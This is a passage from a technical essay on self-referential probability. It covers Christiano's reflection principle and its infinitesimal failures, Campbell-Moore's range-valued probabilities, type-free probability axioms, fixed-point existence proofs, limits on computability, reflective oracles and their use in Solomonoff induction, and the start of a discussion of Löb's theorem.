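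For each ordinary n, P gives probability 1 to "P('G') > 0.3 − 1/n". The models that satisfy all these sentences at once have total weight 1, because countably many sets of weight 0 have a combined weight of 0. So 30% of the weight is on models in which P('G') is below 0.3 but above 0.3 − 1/n for every ordinary n. No ordinary number meets all these conditions, so in these models the gap between P('G') and 0.3 is an infinitesimal, a positive quantity smaller than every ordinary fraction 1/n.

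The excerpt from MIRI's published draft argues that intermediate probabilities are a very minor drawback, since in practice most meaningful assertions have to be treated probabilistically anyway. That is reasonable for the sentence with a threshold of 0.3, but a threshold of 1 is a more uncomfortable case.

### A certainty that P believes to be less than certain

Let G again be equivalent to "P('G') < 1", the sentence that refuted exact introspection. P(G) cannot be below 1, because P would then be certain of G. So P(G) = 1, and this has two consequences:

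- P is certain of G, so P(P('G') < 1) = 1.
- By the outer reflection principle, P(P('G') > 1 − 1/n) = 1 for every n.

P assigns probability 1 to the statement that its probability for G is below 1, and also to the statements that this probability exceeds 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on. All of P's probability therefore lies on nonstandard models, whereas the 0.3 sentence alone required only 30% of it to lie there.

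If T has enough arithmetic to prove general facts about fractions, it proves that any number below 1 is at most 1 − 1/n for some n. P therefore assigns probability 1 to "for some n, P('G') ≤ 1 − 1/n". But for each particular n, P assigns probability 0 to "P('G') ≤ 1 − 1/n". The set of sentences with probability 1 is consistent but ω-inconsistent, like the theory FS.

P violates the Gaifman condition, which requires the probability of "for some n, φ(n)" to be the limit of the probabilities of "φ(0) or φ(1) or ... or φ(n)" as n grows. Here the existential sentence has probability 1 and every finite disjunction has probability 0, the largest possible violation. Campbell-Moore notes the same failure in an earlier construction by Hannes Leitgeb, which adapts a theory of truth that revises truth values in stages. Choosing a different P cannot avoid the violation under the outer reflection principle,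 because the argument assumes only that P is coherent and satisfies that principle.

G is also false if one reads P('G') as the actual probability, because P(G) is 1, not less than 1. So P assigns probability 1 to a false sentence about itself, even though the value it gives for P(G) is off by only an infinitesimal amount.

### Does the principle disquote?

When the draft appeared, Demski objected that the outer reflection principle resembles only one half of disquotation, φ → True('φ'), because it starts from a fact about P(φ) and ends with a belief about P('φ'). A theory of truth with only this half tends to count too many sentences as true, which raises the question of which sentences the other half holds for. Without the other half, it is unclear why a belief about P('φ') should mean anything. Demski asked what would stop P from satisfying the principle trivially, by giving probability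 1 to every sentence of the form "a < P('φ') < b".

Christiano answered that coherence prevents P from assigning probability 1 both to "P('φ') is above a" and to "P('φ') is below a", because P('φ') is a term with a single value in each model. The contrapositive of the reflection principle also supplies the missing direction, from a belief about P('φ') to a fact about P(φ).

Demski then tried to prove a more symmetrical version, in which P(φ) must lie strictly between a and b if P assigns probability 1 to the statement that P('φ') does. Only a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b follows, because P(φ) can equal an endpoint. The threshold-1 sentence G is a counterexample to the strict version, since P assigns probability 1 to "P('G') < 1" but P(G) is exactly 1. When P assigns probability 1 to a "less than" statement about its own values, the statement should therefore be read as "at most". At the endpoints, P assigns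 probability 1 to some false strict inequalities and probability 0 to some true weak ones, such as "P('G') ≥ 1".

Christiano would have preferred exact statements but considered the limitation modest. He compared it to programming, where he never relies on two floating-point numbers being exactly equal. The comparison works when an agent cares whether a probability is about 0.3, but less well when a decision depends on something that P misjudges only infinitesimally.

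### What the principle leaves undetermined

The essay *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* considers sentences that assert their own high probability. Let H be equivalent to "P('H') > a", for a rational a strictly between 0 and 1. If P(H) is above a, P assigns probability 1 to that fact, so P(H) = 1. If P(H) is below a, P likewise assigns probability 1 to that fact, so P(H) = 0. P(H) can also equal a, which is the only consistent value for the liar. The outer reflection principle does not determine which of the three values H has.

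More worrying for an agent is a case from the discussion under *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*. An agent can choose action A or action B. B pays 5. A pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, where G is equivalent to "P('G') < 0.1". Since P(G) = 0.1, A looks worth 9. But suppose the agent estimates the value of A on the assumption that it chooses A. It then needs the ratio

P('G and the agent chooses A') / P('the agent chooses A').

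If the agent chooses B, the probability that it chooses A is 0. The outer reflection principle then forces P('the agent chooses A') to be smaller than every ordinary positive fraction, but allows it to be a positive infinitesimal. The ratio of two infinitesimals can have any value. If the ratio is above 1/2, the agent estimates that A is worth less than 5 and chooses B, as it expected to.

The commenter who constructed the case thought that a coherent and reflective P could have these values, and that something else was therefore needed to pick out a P suitable for decisions. Another participant, who had run into similar problems, considered requiring the reflection principle to hold conditional on each possible action as well. He concluded that this requirement was too strong because, on the assumption that the agent chooses A, A would no longer be the best choice, so the agent would not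 choose it. He suggested comparing actions by their expected values without conditioning on the agent's choice.

### Ranges in place of single probabilities

Campbell-Moore instead drops the assumption that every sentence has a single probability. She extends Kripke's theory of truth, in which sentences acquire truth values in stages and the liar sentence never gets one. She uses a collection of possible worlds, each with a probability measure that describes how likely the agent in that world considers every world to be.

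A sentence of the form "the probability of φ is at least r" becomes true at a world once the worlds where φ is already true have a combined probability of at least r. It becomes false once the worlds where φ is already false have a combined probability above 1 − r. Suppose there are three equally likely worlds, and that so far φ is true in one, false in another and undecided in the third. However the third turns out, the probability of φ will be 1/3 or 2/3. "At least 0.3" is therefore true, "at least 0.7" is false, and "at least 0.5" is still undecided.

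Ordinary sentences are settled after a few stages. In Campbell-Moore's example, an urn holds 30 yellow, 30 blue and 30 red balls. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. Suppose the ball is blue. The agent then considers blue and red equally likely. The stages establish, in order, that the ball is blue, that the agent gives "blue" probability 1/2, and that the agent is certain of giving it probability 1/2. The liar sentence remains unsettled at every stage, and we can say only that its probability lies between 0 and 1.

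Introspection can still hold here if it is stated with a truth predicate: if it is true that the probability of φ is at least r, then the agent is certain that it is at least r. This holds when the agent in each world is certain that it has the probability measure it actually has there. Paradoxical sentences cause no contradiction because neither they nor their negations count as true. A version of the Gaifman condition adapted to ranges can also hold if the underlying measures are countably additive, meaning that the probability of infinitely many exclusive alternatives is the sum of their separate probabilities. The probabilities can therefore all be standard real numbers.

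In return, some of the usual laws of probability fail. For example, the logical truth "the liar is true or it is not" does not get probability 1. The final interpretation uses ordinary logic but has the same mismatch as KF, since both the liar and the statement that the liar is not true hold in it. The accompanying axioms are complete only with the ω-rule, which infers "for every n, φ(n)" from infinitely many premises, one for each n, so an agent that searches for finite proofs cannot apply it.

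Campbell-Moore develops two further options in her thesis. In one, the agent's state is a set of probability functions, as in theories that allow imprecise degrees of belief. The other keeps classical logic and ordinary probabilities but revises the interpretation of the predicate through a transfinite sequence of stages, none of which is clearly the correct one.

### Axioms for type-free probability

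A probability predicate is type-free if it applies to sentences that contain it. In *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024) investigate what properties such a predicate can have if we keep classical logic and single-valued probabilities. Their basic system, RKf, includes the usual probability laws for finitely many alternatives and assigns plain mathematical sentences probability 1 exactly when they are true. It also includes the rule of necessitation, which allows us to infer from a proof of φ that φ has probability 1. It does not allow us to infer φ from "φ has probability 1", because a rational agent can be certain of something false.

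RKf has a standard model, so an agent can use it without believing in infinitesimals. But one cannot add introspection to its axioms, even introspection about certainty alone. Let Pr be the system's probability predicate, and let λ be a sentence equivalent to "Pr(λ) is not 1".

1. By necessitation, it is certain that if Pr(λ) = 1, then λ is false.
2. So if it is certain that Pr(λ) = 1, it is certain that λ is false.
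3. Introspection adds that if Pr(λ) = 1, then it is certain that Pr(λ) = 1.
4. By lines 2 and 3, if Pr(λ) = 1, then λ and its negation both have probability 1, which is impossible. So Pr(λ) is not 1.
5. That is λ, so the system has proved λ. By necessitation, Pr(λ) = 1, which contradicts line 4.

This does not conflict with the outer reflection principle, which is approximate and describes P from outside. Cieśliński and colleagues note that their proof leaves open whether introspection could hold in some model of RKf without being an axiom. The trouble comes from applying necessitation to introspection, which makes the agent certain that introspection holds. The inner reflection principle concerns whether the agent can believe a version of outer reflection.

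One can consistently add the converse, which lets us infer that φ is certain when it is certain that φ is certain. P has the same property because, by the contrapositive of the outer reflection principle, P(φ) = 1 whenever "P('φ') = 1" has positive probability.

The stronger system, RKσ, adds the Gaifman condition as an axiom. It is consistent, and its purely mathematical theorems are correct, but McGee's argument against FS also shows that it is ω-inconsistent. Cieśliński and colleagues consider this almost as bad as a contradiction and reject RKσ as a basis for studying belief. By that standard, the beliefs of Christiano's P are also objectionable, although their ω-inconsistency comes from violating the Gaifman condition rather than from assuming it.

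No consistent extension S of RKf with computably listed axioms proves that every theorem of S has probability 1. Let δ be a sentence equivalent to "δ is provable in S but does not have probability 1". If S proved the general claim, it would refute δ. By necessitation, S would then prove that δ has probability 0 and so, by the general claim, that δ is not provable in S. This would amount to S proving its own consistency, since an inconsistent theory proves every sentence. By Gödel's second theorem, no consistent S can do this. So an agent that reasons in S cannot show that everything a successor proves in S deserves certainty, even though "certain" is weaker than "true". Cieśliński and colleagues leave open whether S could prove the conditional version, that each sentence has probability 1 given that S proves it.

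The other result concerns philosopher Bas van Fraassen's principle that the present probability of φ, given that its later probability will be a, should be a. The principle contradicts RKf if the later moment is the present one, though it then seems trivial. The 0.3 sentence, G, shows how the principle can fail for Christiano's P when intervals replace exact values. It fails only when the condition separates values that are indistinguishable under P. Given that P('G') is at least 0.3, G is certainly false, so its conditional probability is 0, but the principle requires at least 0.3. Given that P('G') lies between 0.29 and 0.31, a condition to which P already assigns probability 1, the conditional probability of G is 0.3, as the principle requires.

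### Should a rational agent be incoherent?

In 2013, the philosopher Michael Caie drew a more radical lesson, that perhaps a rational agent should give up coherence if it clashes with introspection. The usual arguments for coherence compare the agent's degrees of belief with facts that are assumed to be fixed, but Alice's degrees of belief help to determine the facts. Caie therefore proposed judging each possible state of belief by how accurate it would be if she adopted it.

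Suppose Alice gives probability x to "I will be promoted" and y to its negation. Let her inaccuracy be the sum of the squared differences between these probabilities and the sentences' truth values, with 1 for true and 0 for false. If x is below 1/2, she is promoted, and her inaccuracy is (1 − x)² + y². If x is 1/2 or more, she is not promoted, and her inaccuracy is x² + (1 − y)². Coherence requires y = 1 − x, and the best she can then do is x = y = 1/2, with an inaccuracy of 1/2. If she drops coherence and chooses x = 1/2 and y = 1, her inaccuracy falls to 1/4, the lowest possible value. By Caie's criterion, she should therefore give probability 1/2 to being promoted and probability 1 to not being promoted.

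Campbell-Moore rejects the criterion, in work that grew out of a published reply to Caie. She shows that it can also require negative degrees of belief, and different degrees of belief in logically equivalent sentences. It can even require an agent to fail at introspection, which is a problem if the clash with introspection was a reason for giving up coherence. Its requirements also depend on how one measures inaccuracy. She proposes instead that Alice use her current beliefs to estimate the accuracy of each candidate state of belief. If inaccuracy is measured by squared distance and Alice's beliefs are coherent, she will always estimate that her current state is the most accurate, so she has no reason to move to the incoherent one.

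Caie makes a parallel argument using Dutch books, sets of bets that look fair to the agent but together guarantee a loss. In Alice's situation, every degree of belief exposes her to one. If x is below 1/2, she will be promoted, so a bookmaker who knows x buys from her, at price x, a bet that pays 1 if she is promoted. If x is 1/2 or more, she will not be promoted, so he sells her the same bet at price x. Campbell-Moore concludes that Alice should not bet according to her degrees of belief here, rather than that those beliefs are irrational. In *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, Bowen (2021) argues for suspending judgement when an agent's own degree of belief is evidence about the sentence in question.

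Under the outer reflection principle, Alice would stay coherent with x = y = 1/2. She would be certain that her degree of belief was within any given distance of 1/2, and exactly half sure that it was below 1/2. Her boss would see that it was exactly 1/2 and would not promote her.

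## Does such a predicate exist, and can it be computed?

Christiano and his co-authors proved that an assignment satisfying the outer reflection principle exists for any consistent theory T in the original language L. This assignment P is coherent, gives every axiom of T probability 1, and satisfies the principle for every sentence of L′, which is L with the symbol P added.

One cannot build such a P sentence by sentence, because the probability of "P('φ') < 0.3" depends on P(φ), and φ may itself mention P, so the dependence can be circular. The proof instead considers, for each assignment P, the set of all assignments Q that give correct probabilities to statements about P. A fixed-point theorem then shows that some P belongs to its own set, which means it gives correct probabilities to statements about itself.

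### The space of assignments

An assignment is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each sentence of L′, so one can picture it as a point in a cube with infinitely many dimensions. Let A be the set of points that give every axiom of T probability 1 and obey the laws of coherence: equivalent sentences have the same probability, logical truths have probability 1 and contradictions 0, and P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ). (Readers of the draft could not derive the law about equivalent sentences from the others and proposed adding it.)

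Any assignment in A corresponds to a probability distribution over models, as coherence requires. To construct this distribution, we go through the sentences of L′ in a fixed order and build a theory at random. At each sentence φ, we add φ with its probability conditional on everything added so far, and otherwise add its negation. Contradictions have probability 0, so the theory stays consistent at every step. The completed theory settles every sentence, and it has a model because it is consistent. The probability that it contains φ is P(φ).

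A is not empty, because T is consistent and so has a model. T has no axioms about P, so P can stand for any function in that model. Giving probability 1 to the sentences true in the model and 0 to the rest produces a member of A. A is also convex. Averaging preserves all four conditions, so every weighted average of two members is also a member.

Finally, A is compact, meaning that every sequence of assignments in A has a subsequence that converges, sentence by sentence, to an assignment in A. We can find one by choosing a subsequence along which the probability of the first sentence converges, then thinning it so that the probability of the second converges too, and so on. The limit is still in A because each condition is an equation between at most three probabilities, so it still holds in the limit.

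### The assignments that are right about P

For an assignment P in A, let Ref(P) be the set of sentences "a < P('φ') < b" for which a < P(φ) < b holds. Let f(P) be the set of Q in A that give probability 1 to every sentence in Ref(P). P satisfies the outer reflection principle exactly when P is in f(P).

Such a Q always exists. If T and Ref(P) together implied a contradiction, the proof would use only finitely many sentences from Ref(P), and these restrict P('φ') for only finitely many φ. For each of these φ, the intervals all contain P(φ), so they share some rational number. In a model of T, we can interpret the symbol P as a finite table of these rationals, with 0 everywhere else. All the sentences used are then true in that model, so they cannot lead to a contradiction. T and Ref(P) therefore have a common model, and truth in that model gives the required Q. This Q takes only the values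 0 and 1, so it describes P correctly but usually does not describe its own values.

The set f(P) is convex, because if Q₁ and Q₂ both give a sentence probability 1, so does any average of them. The set of reflective assignments, meaning those that are right about themselves, is not convex. Let H be equivalent to "P('H') > 0.3". Some reflective assignments give H probability 1 and others give it 0, so the average of one of each gives it 1/2. Since 1/2 is above 0.3, the outer reflection principle would require that average to give H probability 1. This is why the proof has to treat P and Q as separate assignments until the last step.

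The map f also has a closed graph, meaning that if P₁, P₂, ... converges to P, Q₁, Q₂, ... converges to Q, and each Qₙ is in f(Pₙ), then Q is in f(P). Suppose a < P(φ) < b. From some n onwards, Pₙ(φ) also lies strictly between a and b, so Qₙ assigns probability 1 to "a < P('φ') < b", and so does the limit Q. This step needs the strict inequalities because if P(φ) were equal to b, the values Pₙ(φ) could approach b from above without ever entering the interval.

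By Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, if f assigns to every point of a non-empty, compact, convex set a non-empty, convex subset of that set, and f has a closed graph, then some point x belongs to f(x). Kakutani proved this for finite-dimensional spaces in 1941, and Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg extended it in 1952 to infinite-dimensional spaces such as the one here. Applying it to A gives a P that belongs to f(P).

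### The proof on one sentence

Let G be equivalent to "P('G') < 0.3", and let x = P(G). We consider only the probability of G and ask what value Q can give it.

If x is below 0.3, every Q in f(P) gives probability 1 to "P('G') < 0.3". That sentence is G, so Q(G) = 1. If x is above 0.3, Q gives probability 1 to "P('G') > 0.3", so Q(G) = 0. If x is exactly 0.3, the sentences in Ref(P) confine P('G') to ever narrower intervals around 0.3 but do not determine whether it is above or below 0.3. It is slightly below 0.3 in some models and slightly above in others. Mixing these models can give Q(G) any value from 0 to 1.

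The graph of this map runs along the top of the unit square until x = 0.3, drops vertically to the bottom, and continues along the bottom. The diagonal, where Q(G) = x, crosses it once, on the vertical stretch at 0.3, so the fixed point is P(G) = 0.3.

A coauthor wrote in the discussion under *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* that they had tried closed intervals "a fair bit" without success. The example shows why the obvious version fails. If P(G) is 0.3, it lies in the closed interval from 0.3 to 0.4, so Q would have to give probability 1 to "P('G') is at least 0.3" and therefore 0 to G. The map would then send 0.3 only to 0, and without the vertical stretch its graph would jump over the diagonal.

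Applying the map repeatedly does not lead to the fixed point. If the first guess for P(G) is 0.2, the next value is 1, then 0, then 1 again, and so on forever. For this sentence, one can find the fixed point, 0.3, by looking at the graph. But the theorem requires a fixed point for all sentences at once, many of which mention each other's probabilities, and the proof gives no method for finding one.

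### What the theorem leaves open

A misprint in the first draft restricted the theorem to the sentences of L. Tarski's truth predicate for a lower language would satisfy that version, because given any model of T, the symbol P can assign 1 to each sentence of L that is true in that model and 0 to each that is false.

The P whose existence the theorem guarantees is not unique. Take again the sentence H, equivalent to "P('H') > 0.3", and restrict A to the assignments that give H probability 1. For any such P, Ref(P) contains "0.3 < P('H') < 2", which implies H, so every Q in f(P) also gives H probability 1. Thus f maps the restricted set into itself, and Kakutani's theorem gives a fixed point there. The same argument gives another fixed point where H has probability 0. Two agents therefore need a further rule to settle on the same reflective P.

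Christiano guessed that no single model can have positive probability under any of these fixed points P, and a participant in the discussion sketched a proof. Let ψ be any sentence with positive probability, and choose a rational p between one third and two thirds of P(ψ). The diagonal lemma gives a sentence σ equivalent to "ψ, and P('σ') < p". If P(σ) were below p, "P('σ') < p" would have probability 1, so P(σ) would equal P(ψ), which is more than p. If P(σ) were above p, σ would have probability 0. So P(σ) is exactly p, and σ splits ψ into two parts, each with at most two thirds of ψ's probability. Each part can be split again in the same way, without limit. A complete theory settles every sentence, so it falls into one of the parts at every stage, and its probability is therefore 0. So nobody can specify P by listing models and giving each a weight.

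T's axioms must also be sentences of L, so its schemas do not cover formulas that contain P. If T is PA, its induction principle does not apply to "the n-th sentence has probability above 1/2". A participant in the discussion pointed out that this could leave gaps in applications and proposed requiring only that T be consistent with Ref(P) for every coherent P. Christiano agreed that this looked workable. The argument above already shows that it works for induction. That argument lets P stand for a finite table, which can be written out in L, so every instance of induction that mentions P turns into one that does not.

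Axioms about particular values of P are harder to add. The announcement mentions hopes for a set theory in which every condition φ(x) has a set S such that "x is in S" is as probable as φ(x). For the condition "x is not in x", which produces Russell's paradox in ordinary set theory, this would give "S is in S" probability 1/2. But Christiano noted that most coherent assignments contradict such an axiom, so f(P) would often be empty and the proof would fail. MIRI said a paper on the application to set theory was forthcoming, while Yudkowsky warned that the idea could easily come to nothing.

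### Why no program can compute P

Yudkowsky called the result nonconstructive because it shows that P exists but not how to compute it. No better proof could supply a program for computing P. Suppose a program takes any sentence φ and returns a rational number g(φ) within 1/4 of P(φ). T can verify the program's calculations. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "g('G') < 1/2".

1. If g(G) is below 1/2, T proves this by calculation and so proves G. Then P(G) = 1, and g(G) must be at least 3/4.
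2. If g(G) is 1/2 or more, T proves that too and so refutes G. Then P(G) = 0, and g(G) must be at most 1/4.

Both cases lead to a contradiction. The argument uses only the facts that P assigns probability 1 to theorems of T and 0 to sentences T refutes. A participant in the discussion asked whether P would become computable if the outer reflection principle required slightly less than certainty. It would not, because the argument doesn't use that principle. To be computable, P would have to stop assigning these probabilities to every sentence that T proves or refutes. Logical inductors, which are computable processes that keep revising the probabilities they assign to sentences, drop this requirement and become coherent only in the limit.

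The next best property is limit computability. A number is limit computable if some program prints an endless series of guesses that converge to it, though there may be no way to tell how close the current guess is. If a program can list the axioms of T, at least one reflective P is limit computable. Every requirement on P, including each instance of the outer reflection principle, involves only finitely many probabilities and can be written with weak inequalities. For example, the instance for φ, a and b requires that P(φ) ≤ a, or P(φ) ≥ b, or P('a < P('φ') < b') = 1. A program can list these requirements and check whether the first n of them have a solution.

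The program tentatively places the probability of the first sentence in the lower half of the interval from 0 to 1, and switches to the upper half if the requirements listed so far rule out the lower half. It then halves the range for the second sentence, returns to the first, and continues this way through all the sentences. Once the earlier choices have settled, each choice changes at most once. By compactness, if no finite number of requirements rules out a choice, some P meets all of them and agrees with that choice. The theorem guarantees that some P meets all the requirements before any choices are made. But the program can never confirm that a choice is final, because a requirement it has not yet reached may overturn it.

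### What limit computation costs

Ideally, the guesses would also converge on the truth. Consider Π₁ sentences, which have the form "for every n, φ(n)", where a program can check φ(n) for each n. Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes is an example. As a reasoner confirms more instances of such a claim, it should perhaps become more confident in the claim, with a limit of 1 if the claim is true. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that if the guesses behave this way, they must go wrong on some Π₂ sentences. These have the form "for every m there is an n such that φ(m, n)", as in "for every number there is a larger pair of twin primes".

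Let P₁, P₂, ... be a computable sequence of assignments that converges to a coherent P, and suppose P gives every true Π₁ sentence probability 1. Choose any small rational ε > 0, and let S be a Π₂ sentence equivalent to "for every m there is an n > m such that Pₙ('S') < ε".

1. Suppose S is false. Then for some m, Pₙ(S) is at least ε for every n above m.
2. That last claim is a true Π₁ sentence, so P gives it probability 1. It implies that S is false, so P(S) = 0.
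3. But then Pₙ(S) converges to 0 and must fall below ε, which contradicts line 1. So S is true.
4. Since S is true, Pₙ(S) is below ε again and again, so its limit P(S) is at most ε.

For every ε > 0, P thus gives some true sentence a probability of at most ε. So the limit-computable P above either gives some true Π₁ sentence a probability below 1 or gives true Π₂ sentences probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. The outer reflection principle neither causes this problem nor helps with it, because S concerns the computable assignments P₁, P₂, ... and does not contain the symbol P.

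### Reflective oracles

Much of P's difficulty comes from quantifiers over all numbers. A reflective oracle keeps the fixed point but answers questions only about what programs do. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, consider programs that can flip coins and can also call an oracle O. A query to O consists of a program M and a rational number p, and it amounts to the question "is the probability that M returns 1 greater than p?" M may call O too. Suppose that M halts with probability 1 and always returns 0 or 1. O is reflective if it meets two conditions:

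- If M returns 1 with probability above p, O answers 1.
- If M returns 1 with probability below p, O answers 0.

If the probability is exactly p, O may answer at random, with any odds. Every call is an independent draw, even if the query is the same.

Suppose M queries O on whether M returns 1 with probability above 1/2, then returns the opposite of the answer. If O always answered 1, M would always return 0, and the answer would be wrong. Always answering 0 fails in the same way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a 2025 paper on agents that predict one another, uses this example and concludes that any reflective oracle must answer 1 to this query with probability exactly 1/2.

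With a threshold of 0.3 instead of 1/2, the machine behaves like the sentence G. M returns 1 exactly when O answers "not above 0.3", so the only stable state is for O to give that answer 30% of the time and M to return 1 with probability 0.3. Christiano's P needs nonstandard models to represent uncertainty about its own value, but the oracle needs only ordinary numbers because it represents that uncertainty by randomizing its answers.

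The existence proof closely follows the one for P. Fallenstein and colleagues assign values to query(M, p), the probability that O answers 1, and eval(M), the supposed probability that M returns 1. query(M, p) must be 1 if eval(M) is above p and 0 if it is below p. eval(M) must also fit M's next step. For example, if M flips a fair coin, eval(M) must be the average of the values for the two states that can follow. If M calls O, the average must be weighted by the probabilities of O's answers. The set of all possible assignments is compact and convex, and the map from each assignment to those that fit it has a closed graph. The infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem therefore yields a fixed point.

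The step-by-step conditions do not determine eval(M) if M may run forever. If a program only loops, each step leads to a state just like the last, so any value satisfies the conditions. In general, eval(M) lies between the probability that M returns 1 and the probability that it does not return 0. If M returns 1 half the time, returns 0 a fifth of the time and otherwise loops, eval(M) may be anything from 0.5 to 0.8. The oracle answers as if M always halted and returned 1 with probability eval(M).

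### Agents with a reflective oracle

An agent can use such an oracle to choose the better of two actions without simulating a world that contains the agent itself. Fallenstein and colleagues describe a world that pays $20 for action 0 and $15 for action 1. Scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the utilities could be 1 for $20 and 0.75 for $15. Let E be a program that returns 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, where u₀ and u₁ are the utilities of actions 0 and 1. In this example, the probability is 0.375. The agent asks O whether E returns 1 with probability above 1/2 and performs the action whose number O returns. O returns 0, so the agent gets $20. In general, the agent picks an action with the highest expected utility if and only if O is reflective on this query.

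Fallenstein and colleagues show that when several agents use the same reflective oracle, they always play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails at random with equal odds, and the agents get this randomness from the oracle's answers. Every Nash equilibrium also arises from some reflective oracle, so a game with several equilibria has several reflective oracles, and the definition does not specify which one to use. A participant in the 2013 discussion had already sketched the same link to Nash equilibria for Christiano's P, with agents that compare actions by their expected payoffs under P.

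### How far one can compute the oracle

For finitely many queries, one can find the oracle's answers by solving a game. Suppose there are n queries, their programs call the oracle only on queries from the same list, and no program makes more than B calls. Fallenstein and colleagues construct a game with n(2B + 1) players, each with two options. One player stands for each query, and the probability that this player chooses option 1 is the probability that the oracle answers 1. Other players copy these probabilities to supply independent draws, and the rest keep the copies accurate by playing a variant of Matching Pennies against them. Any method for finding Nash equilibria can therefore find the oracle's answers.

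The whole oracle is not computable, but *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that some reflective oracle is limit computable. The paper also shows that, surprisingly, programs cannot in general use reflective oracles to decide whether other programs halt. If they could, a program with access to a limit-computable reflective oracle O could compute any limit-computable number to a given precision in finite time, since the ability to decide halting is enough for that. It could therefore estimate, to within 1/3, the probability that O answers 1 when asked whether this same program returns 1 with probability above 1/2. It could then return 0 if the estimate was above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. If it returned 1, O would have to answer 1 with probability 1, so the estimate would be at least 2/3 and the program would have returned 0 instead. If it returned 0, O would have to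 answer 1 with probability 0, so the estimate would be at most 1/3 and the program would have returned 1 instead. Reflective oracles avoid this contradiction because they can randomise in borderline cases, which removes the information needed to decide halting.

### A predictor inside its own class of hypotheses

Fallenstein and colleagues left it to future work to apply their oracles to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that weighs all computable hypotheses about a sequence of bits and favours those with short programs. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) explains what the oracle changes. The usual class of hypotheses includes programs that may fail to halt. It contains a best predictor, which, for any hypothesis in the class, gives every string of bits at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the hypothesis gives it. But this predictor's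 forecasts for the next bit are only limit computable, so a hypothesis that uses them can fall outside the class. Adding an ordinary, deterministic oracle makes these forecasts computable but also enlarges the class, and the forecasts of the new class's best predictor cannot be computed with that oracle.

A reflective oracle stops the regress at the first level. The oracle's values for looping programs fill in the missing probabilities, so every program yields a full set of forecasts. The best predictor is itself a program with access to the oracle, and so is any hypothesis that uses the predictor's forecasts.

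Kusum uses this to show that the predictor learns a rule even when it covers only some of the bits. For example, every even-numbered bit might repeat the one before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had shown that ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn the rule for the even bits. They made the odd bits depend on Solomonoff induction's forecasts so that it keeps assigning the correct even bit a probability well below 1.

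With the oracle, one can define a hypothesis that copies the predictor's forecasts at odd positions and predicts a repetition at even ones. On the actual sequence, the hypothesis differs from the predictor only at even positions, where it gives the correct bit probability 1. The product of the predictor's probabilities for the correct even bits must therefore stay above a fixed positive number, so those probabilities converge to 1. Lattimore and colleagues found that a normalised version of the ordinary predictor also learns such rules, but left open whether this extends to rules that give only probabilities. Kusum proves the extension only for the reflective predictor.

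The more general result concerns a rule that gives a lower and an upper bound for the probability of each next bit. Let dₜ be the distance between the predictor's forecast at step t and the range the rule permits. If the true process respects the bounds, the expected sum of all the dₜ² is at most (K + C)(ln 2)/2, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the bounds and C is a constant that does not depend on the rule. This limit is lower for rules that a shorter program can compute. Kusum also shows that the forecasts are calibrated on every sequence, in a weighted sense. For example, among the bits to which the predictor gives a probability of about 0.7 of being 1, about 70% turn out to be 1, as long as such forecasts keep occurring.

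The same regress arises in games, because each player's best strategy depends on what the others will do. A player has a grain of truth if it gives positive prior probability to the strategies the others use. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, from 2025, considers games with successive moves and gives all players access to one reflective oracle, so they can reason consistently about each other's strategies. Since the oracle is at best limit computable, no program can exactly play a strategy that relies on it.

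## Why does Löb's theorem not apply to the predicate?

Besides the diagonal lemma, the proof of Löb's theorem uses only the three derivability conditions: D1 (if T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ), D2 (T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ)) and D3 (T ⊢ □φ → □□φ). Nothing in the proof depends on □ meaning "provable", so Löb's theorem would also hold for belief if "P believes φ" met all three conditions. T has no axioms about the symbol P and proves very little about its values, so to test this we need a counterpart of "T ⊢ φ". The natural choice is certainty, P(φ) = 1. Whatever follows logically from sentences with probability 1 also has probability 1, so the purely logical steps of the proof still work.

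### Belief as probability 1

Let □₁φ stand for "P('φ') = 1". D1 then requires that P(□₁φ) = 1 whenever P(φ) = 1. The threshold-1 liar G is a counterexample, since P(G) = 1 but P(□₁G) = 0. Even for a plain truth such as 0 = 0, the outer reflection principle only makes P assign probability 1 to "P('0 = 0') > 0.99", "P('0 = 0') > 0.999" and so on, not to "P('0 = 0') = 1". Modus ponens does hold on this reading, because if φ → ψ and φ both have probability 1, so does ψ.

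In RKf, the axiom system of Cieśliński and colleagues, "⊢" means provability from the axioms. D1 and D2 hold in RKf, but adding D3, the introspection principle, makes the system inconsistent. So does adding the principle that if φ is less than certain, then it is certain that φ is less than certain.

### Belief as probability above a threshold

An agent acting under uncertainty usually does not require certainty. Let □ₚφ stand for "P('φ') > p", where p is a rational number below 1, and take p = 0.9. D1 now holds, because if P(φ) = 1, then P(φ) lies strictly between 0.9 and 2, so by outer reflection P assigns probability 1 to □ₚφ.

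D2 fails because modus ponens loses certainty. Suppose P divides its weight as follows:

- φ and ψ are both true: 0.90
- φ is true and ψ is false: 0.05
- φ and ψ are both false: 0.05

Then φ has probability 0.95, and so does φ → ψ, which is false only in the second case. Both premises are above the threshold, but ψ, with probability 0.90, is not. In general, if two premises have probabilities 1 − a and 1 − b, the conclusion is only guaranteed a probability of at least 1 − a − b. With twenty premises at 0.95, the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.

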